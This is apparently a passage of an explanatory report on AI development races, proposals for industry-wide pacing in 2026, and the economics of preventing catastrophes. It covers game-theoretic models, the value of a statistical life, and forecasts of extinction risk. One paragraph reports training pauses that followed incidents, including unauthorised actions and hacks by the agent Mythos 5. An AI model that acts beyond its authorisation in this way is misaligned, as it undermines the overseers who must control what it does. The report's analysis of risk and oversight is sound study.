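If disaster is likely enough, racing breaks down because the firm that is ahead does better to wait. The leader controls how far capability exceeds safety, at least until its rival catches up. When two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by stopping. But a firm that pauses alone makes its rival the leader, with the leader's reason to wait, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium.

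Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

### When pacing pays as well as racing

A simple case shows how much danger it takes before two firms would prefer to pace together. Suppose the hazard is a constant h a year whenever capability is above the safety level, and the firms start level with each other and with safety. They discount future profits at a rate of r a year. Each firm's value, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is then:

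- 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) if both race, because profits grow at α − β a year but a disaster may end them
- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, because profits grow more slowly but there is no danger

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where the left side is the hazard the firms avoid by pacing and the right side is the profit growth they give up. The discount rate cancels out.

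If α − β is 0.1 and safety rises at half the firms' top speed, the hazard has to be at least 0.05, or about 5% a year. If safety rises at only a quarter of that speed, the bar is 0.075, because pacing now means giving up more growth. With a discount rate of 25% a year, the firms' values are:

| Hazard rate | Both race | Both pace, g = 0.5 | Both pace, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
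| 6% a year | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 9% a year | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

At a hazard of 6%, the firms would prefer to pace if safety kept up reasonably well, but to race if it lagged further behind.

A capability acceleration can raise the bar even more. Suppose the firms' top speed doubles while safety progress stays the same, and profits still follow capability as before. Racing then raises profits by 20% a year instead of 10%, while pacing still raises them by 5%, so the bar goes from 5% to 15%. But if the hazard grows with the gap, racing also becomes more dangerous, because faster firms get further above the safety level. Faster progress therefore makes joint pacing less attractive unless the danger rises steeply enough to make up for the extra profit.

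The bar compares both firms pacing with both firms racing. The cutoffs between the three regions are different because they depend on equilibrium, which also requires that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. At an intermediate hazard the firms clear the bar, so both would do at least as well by pacing, but they can still end up racing because each expects the other to race. A credible agreement might be enough to get them to pace instead. At a low hazard an agreement would not last, so a government that wanted the firms to slow down would have to change what they gain from speed.

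Developers may also disagree about which region they are in. Two developers could accept the same model but reach opposite conclusions about pacing if one puts the hazard at 1% a year and the other at 20%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about harm to everyone else.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

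Pacing works in this model because a firm that starts racing gains little before its rival responds. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing raises its profits by 20% a year instead of 5%, and its rival's profits shrink by 5%. If the rival notices at once and races too, almost all of that advantage disappears.

AI companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. With a six-month delay, a firm that secretly raced while its rival paced at half speed would be three months of full-speed progress ahead by the time the rival found out. A longer delay increases what a firm gains by breaking away and makes pacing harder to sustain.

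Outside inspection could therefore help rivals slow down even if the inspectors couldn't punish anyone, because it would shorten the time in which a company could get ahead unseen.

### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. When one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the research share the rule would set, the other two slow down, but by less than the rule would require.

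Each lab accounts for a third of the total hazard in the model. By a rough calculation, if one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule and its rivals didn't respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. If all three slowed, it would fall to about 6%. Since the rivals do slow somewhat, one lab's restraint would bring the chance below 61%. However, the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint later, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

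Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much by speeding up as before.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs put more work into safety. In the model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 54%. A common rule on speed with the same safety share lowers it to 4%.

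### What developers proposed and did in 2026

In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked for ways to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) quotes their claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry. The American government was already restricting individual models. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

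The first pauses in training followed security incidents. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for the whole industry:

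1. Companies give independent evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing.

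OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models later in September. That month it also published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

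Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities until 14 days after training, though it may use the model for safety work. It also delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay followed no incident and was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

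Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise those limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, and that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

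OpenAI proposes comparing models by their *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 in one place and 1/16 in another, its perplexity over the two is 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely words.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release. In its proposal, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

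### Delays that nobody outside can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks refining them anyway, in which case the delay would barely slow its work.

Some evidence suggests the delay is real. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in an October filing that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the filing doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited without its safety concerns.

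The 14-day rule is even harder to check because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Researchers who use a new model to study how it reasons may also learn how to make the next one more capable.

A real delay can reduce danger even when nobody can verify it, but rivals have little reason to match a delay they can't see. OpenAI makes the same argument for shared standards, since a company that slows down on its own doesn't know whether others are slowing down too.

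Embedded evaluators are the most direct remedy, and Anthropic has begun working with them. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. But checking whether a company has delayed training may require less access than checking whether its models are safe. An evaluator could confirm when a large training run began and how much computing power it used without telling rivals anything about the method.

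OpenAI's perplexity measure would be harder to verify because, according to Diario TI, the company calculates its figures from internal code that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable with little change in its perplexity.

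### Whether a speed limit protects the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules of this kind would let the largest developers shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he says that companies with large legal teams would write the rules, and that Amodei has no plan to check the power of the officials who enforce them.

The economic models give this objection some support. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profit and leaves out what customers lose when better products arrive late. Companies that agreed to such a rule would be acting much like a cartel, even if the agreement also made everyone safer. That is a reason for a government to set the limits instead of the companies, although companies can influence governments too.

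A rule's design also affects how much it protects the leaders. An expensive licence for every developer would burden small companies most. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader and let followers catch up. In the models of racing, however, a shorter lead can leave the leader less room for safety, so the fairest rule for competitors isn't necessarily the safest.

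Protection from competition might even reduce the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers devote less of their resources to speed when there are fewer developers. But the model doesn't account for the greater power a few companies would have over everyone else if only they controlled very powerful AI.

The companies don't appear to be slowing down equally. Freedom Bunker lists four releases in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. The releases suggest that Google wasn't holding products back to match its rivals, though they don't show how quickly it was training its next model.

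### Whether the steps are large enough

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, thinks Anthropic's steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each would then add 84 days.

The proposed law looks more effective by the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. But both totals assume that the company makes no progress while it waits. Its staff could keep working with the previous model, prepare data and build data centres. If that work would have taken most of the waiting period even without the rule, the rule would add much less time.

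A six-week delay would use up half of the developer's three-month lead in the opening example. In Gan's model, it would lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 75% to about 72% if all three labs at full speed delayed, or to about 74% if only one did.

Häggström would prefer Anthropic to stop on its own and warn the public. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes developers can make it safe.

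Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses numbers to argue for staying in the race. If things would go well 80% of the time when Anthropic leads and 60% when another developer does, then Anthropic stopping on its own would raise the chance of a disaster from 20% to 40%. The argument has the same structure as Tan's example of a developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals.

The argument assumes that Anthropic really is that much safer, which is hard for its own managers to judge impartially, and that stopping wouldn't change how anyone else behaved. If Anthropic's exit had even a one-in-three chance of bringing about a general halt that reduced the danger to zero, the overall chance of disaster would be about 27%, still higher than the 20% if it stayed. A one-in-two chance would make the two choices equal. So stopping alone would reduce the danger only if it were more likely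 than not to lead other companies or governments to bring about a halt, unless Anthropic's safety advantage is smaller than the example assumes.

### Whether China would catch up

According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress. On this view, if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would be less likely than many people expect to carry on at the same speed and take the lead.

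The analysis compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by *drafting*, or riding close behind the leader. They can train on the answers of American models (*distillation*), copy techniques that American companies have already proven, and buy training materials more cheaply a few months later.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, measured by public releases. To estimate how far behind they would be without drafting, the analysis relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers appear to make up about half of that, or 6.5 months, through distillation. The author thinks the full benefit of drafting is somewhat larger. The author also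 thinks the real American lead may be two months longer than releases suggest, because American companies keep their best models internal for longer.

The analysis then considers two kinds of slowdown:

- **Limits on computing power or on the use of AI for AI research** would cost American companies part of their lead but probably not all of it.
- **Longer delays before release** would probably preserve the lead. If American companies held models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from.

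A simple calculation tests the first conclusion. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power while drafting still gained China 6.5 months, their lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 3.3. If they gave up three quarters, it would disappear. This may overstate the loss, because drafting would probably help China less once the leaders had slowed down, but the size of the limit still matters a great deal.

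Recent reports suggest that Chinese developers depend on American technology. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

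China may become less dependent on foreign computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. Z.AI and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei's processors. Z.AI also says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size. If such methods work as well as the company claims, the estimate based on computing power overstates the American advantage.

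Amodei takes the risk from China more seriously than the ChinaTalk analysis does. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, and he supports pacing only alongside tight export controls and attempts at an agreement with China. On those figures, an American slowdown of a year or two could erase the lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward instead of following.

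ChinaTalk's argument is hardest to defend when applied to automated AI research. Its own analysis finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, the skill AI most needs to build its successors. It is also difficult to stop Chinese developers from learning from American coding models. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and anyone can test whether the code works. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would slow American companies in the area where their lead over China is smallest.

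Longer release delays avoid much of this problem because they give Chinese developers less to copy, but they don't slow capability progress inside American companies. They also keep each company's best models hidden from its American rivals for longer, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An American government that relied on these delays would need evaluators inside the companies to keep the domestic race visible.

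## How to value the prevention of a rare catastrophe

Even if rival developers slow down together, some danger remains, and governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The usual economic rule is to put each additional unit of money or work where it reduces expected loss most. This can lead to very different priorities from starting with the largest hazard.

Suppose hazard A has an expected loss of $400 billion and hazard B has one of $20 billion. Nobody knows a cheap way to prevent A, so each billion dollars spent on it removes only 0.5% of its remaining expected loss, while each billion spent on B removes 20% of B's. The first billion saves $2 billion if it goes to A and $4 billion if it goes to B. The fourth billion spent on B still saves about $2.05 billion, but the fifth saves only about $1.64 billion. A government with $4 billion should therefore spend all of it on B,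 the smaller hazard. With a larger budget, it should then spend about $40 billion on A before returning to B.

### What a statistical life is worth

Governments compare deaths with costs by using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though this doesn't mean anyone would accept $10 million to die.

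*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

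Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in a country, and a programme cuts its probability from 1% to 0.9%. That saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. The programme will most likely save nobody, because the catastrophe probably wouldn't have happened. But it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving all 340 million.

The next table assumes that the programme always removes a tenth of the risk, and shows how its value changes with the starting probability and the cost:

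| Starting risk | Expected lives saved | Value | Benefit per dollar if it costs $100 billion | Benefit per dollar if it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 million | $34 trillion | $340 | $34 |
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | $34 | $3.40 |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $340 billion | $3.40 | $0.34 |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | $34 billion | $0.34 | $0.03 |

If the programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, every benefit in the table would be ten times smaller. The starting probability affects these benefits because the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, but a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion whether the risk starts at 1% or 10%. So people who disagree about the total risk may still agree about a measure if they expect it to lower the risk by the same number of percentage points.

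The $34 trillion in the first row is less reliable than the other values. It implies that each person would pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, to lower their chance of death by one percentage point. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk may be unable to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

Timing matters too, because governments discount future benefits. If the $3.4 trillion benefit arrived in ten years, it would be worth about $2.5 trillion today at a discount rate of 3% a year and $1.7 trillion at 7%.

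### The case from present people's interests

One common argument for preventing extinction appeals to the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base their policy on this argument, because it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing.

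They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate the risk over the next century by combining Toby Ord's figures of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would be about 1%, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.

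Shulman and Thornley then value a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research:

1. The measures cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
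3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces its value to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

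The first step is the weakest, because the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. With their other cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.062 percentage points, or 0.077 if only Americans alive today count.

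The total is also a poor guide to whether AI spending is worthwhile. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some parts would fail it, so a government that follows the marginal-return rule has to test each part separately. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

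The pandemic measures can also be justified without estimates for unprecedented disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. By that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what a country should spend on reducing this risk if AI development goes ahead. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the response to Covid-19 may not have been optimal, so he uses a model to estimate the best level of spending on reducing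 AI risk.

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. They should keep spending until the consumption they give up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival. If G is total spending, measured in years of national income, the remaining risk is:

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ᴳ

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's income would remove. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, spending could remove half of it, and spending a year's income would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

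Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, leaving a risk of 0.67%. The result varies with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
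| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's income would remove only 20% of the removable risk, that is too little to justify the baseline budget. If it would remove 80%, a budget smaller than the baseline can eliminate most of that risk.

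Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes such work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. In Jones's model, doubt about this assumption would lower the baseline risk, and halving that risk would reduce the best share to 8.3%.

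These shares appear much too high, because the March 2025 version of the paper seems to undercount the cost. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for ageing and discounting, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income. The programme would therefore cost about four times as much as it is worth.

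Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year's sacrifice when calculating the cost. If both calculations used ten years, the best level of spending at the baseline would be zero. Some spending would become worthwhile at a starting risk of about 2.4%, and the 15.8% share would be the best level at a starting risk of 10%.

Spending tens of billions of dollars a year could still be worthwhile even if spending 8% of GDP would not be. Jones bases his estimate of effectiveness on what spending an entire year's income would achieve, which is a poor guide to the first few billion dollars. At his baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by at least 20 times as much, though across three kinds of catastrophe, because they choose measures that look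 unusually cost-effective. DT Next, an Indian news outlet, puts actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, so current decisions depend mostly on what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

Other large figures in this literature measure *willingness to pay*, the most a society would give up to remove a risk completely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that even at AI experts' lowest estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. This is an upper limit on spending rather than a recommended budget. A patient's willingness to pay $50,000 for a certain cure doesn't justify paying that much for a treatment that works one time in a hundred.

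### When several catastrophes threaten

Willingness to pay also can't simply be added up across catastrophes, because each payment leaves a society poorer and makes the next one more painful. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics alone is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. If preventing each of several other catastrophes is worth a similar amount, preventing them all is not worth the sum of those amounts.

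Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each prevention project alone can lead a government to choose the wrong set. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and at that date.

Martin and Pindyck measure wellbeing in each period as −1 divided by consumption, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. A loss therefore hurts more when people are already poor. The total for the two periods, where a number closer to zero is better, is:

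| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Considered separately, each project passes the usual test, because people would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe and prevention costs only 35%. But after paying to prevent one, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than it costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent exactly one, even though the two are identical.

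The threat of a second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable. People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent the first if both threatened, but 33% if it were the only threat. The second would leave them poorer in the future, when a further loss would hurt more.

For larger sets of projects, Martin and Pindyck derive a rule that they summarise as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let B be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K the cost, both measured as proportional changes in wellbeing. A government should choose the set of projects with the highest value of:

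(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

A government that starts with the best single project and then adds others can miss the best combination. Suppose the first project has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while the second and third each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The first project scores 1.33, higher than either of the others alone. But the second and third together score 1.41, and adding the first lowers the score to 1.37.

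Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real hazards, using what they call rough numbers. Preventing each hazard on its own is worth more than it costs, but a government should not prevent all seven. With a risk aversion of 2, it should prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, because that would be unusually severe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. AI is not on the list, and the estimates for several of the hazards are speculative.

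The ordinary test still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend would cost about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American GDP, so a government can safely evaluate them one at a time, which it could not do with a programme that took 8% of GDP. The test also works at any scale if risk aversion is exactly 1, because benefits and costs then combine in the same way.

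### When developers turn safety into speed

All these calculations take the reduction in risk as given. In a race, the actual reduction may be smaller because of risk compensation, which Stafford and colleagues found in their model of two states.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled the trade-off between safety and performance in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. In the model, a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which earns more if no disaster occurs. A safety breakthrough makes systems of any given capability safer, but it also lets developers move to systems that were previously too dangerous, and competition pushes them to do so.

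An invented example shows the possible outcomes. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% for each unit of performance, and developers have settled at 10 units, so the risk is 10%. A new method then halves the risk at every level:

- **No offset:** developers stay at 10 units, and the risk falls to 5%.
- **Partial offset:** they move up to 14 units, and the risk falls only to 7%. The response has cancelled 40% of the benefit.
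- **Complete offset:** they move up to 20 units, and the risk is 10% again.

The offset depends partly on how close developers are to the *performance boundary*, the point beyond which further gains are too expensive to be practical. If the boundary in this example is 12 units, the risk cannot stay above 6%. Developers already at the boundary could not raise performance further, so their risk would fall from 12% to 6% and the full benefit would remain.

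Surprisingly, safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, because they are already at the boundary and can't speed up further. Developers who hold back for safety reasons can respond to a small improvement by speeding up, which may cancel the benefit. A large enough improvement still lowers the risk, because once these developers reach the boundary, any further improvement makes them safer.

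According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety improvement can raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. It also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research leads to new technology that moves the boundary, in which case some offset would occur even among careless developers. This seems realistic for AI because some safety research also makes models more useful.

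A similar leak can occur through budgets. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split their spending between safety and performance. If a government pays for safety work that a developer would have funded anyway, the developer can move its own money to performance. The grant then raises safety spending by less than its full amount, unless the developer has to maintain its own safety spending.

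In Gan's simulation, when safety research became 25% more productive, racing labs offset about a quarter of the benefit by speeding up, and the chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points. If an AI safety programme appeared to be worth $3.4 trillion, an offset of that size would reduce its value to about $2.6 trillion. A complete offset would reduce it to nothing, even if the research itself succeeded.

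In Gan's model, preventing a decline in safety research is worth more than achieving an improvement of the same size, because the losses from the decline are larger than the gains from the improvement. When safety research becomes 25% less productive, racing labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 89%. Delay is less useful to them because each month of it yields less safety knowledge.

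Labs also speed up under Gan's common rule, so the offset doesn't require a race. When safety research is 25% more productive, the rule raises the share for capability research from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 5.8% to 4.9%. When the labs race, the same improvement lowers the chance by nine percentage points despite the offset, about ten times as much, because there is much more risk to remove.

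## Deciding when the probability is unknown or tiny

Calculating the expected loss from an AI catastrophe requires a probability, which raises two separate problems. The probability may be unknown. Informed people's estimates range from far below 1% to 70%, and none of them can prove the others wrong. Or the probability may be known but so small that it matters only because the possible loss is enormous. Better evidence could solve the first problem but not the second, because a government that knew the chance was one in a trillion would still have to decide whether to base its policy on it.

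### How far the estimates diverge

The most careful early estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. The participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They argued in teams, with prizes for good explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. The AI forecasts in the table below come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

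In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to another panel, this time asking for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The estimates appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a broader definition that included permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the survey's wording and results.

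The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, has given several estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe under different conditions. Its members put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at about 70% if the world stays on its current path, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. Rodriguez and Cox report that he still sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the group's "Plan A". In that plan, which *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

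| Forecasters | Event | Deadline and condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
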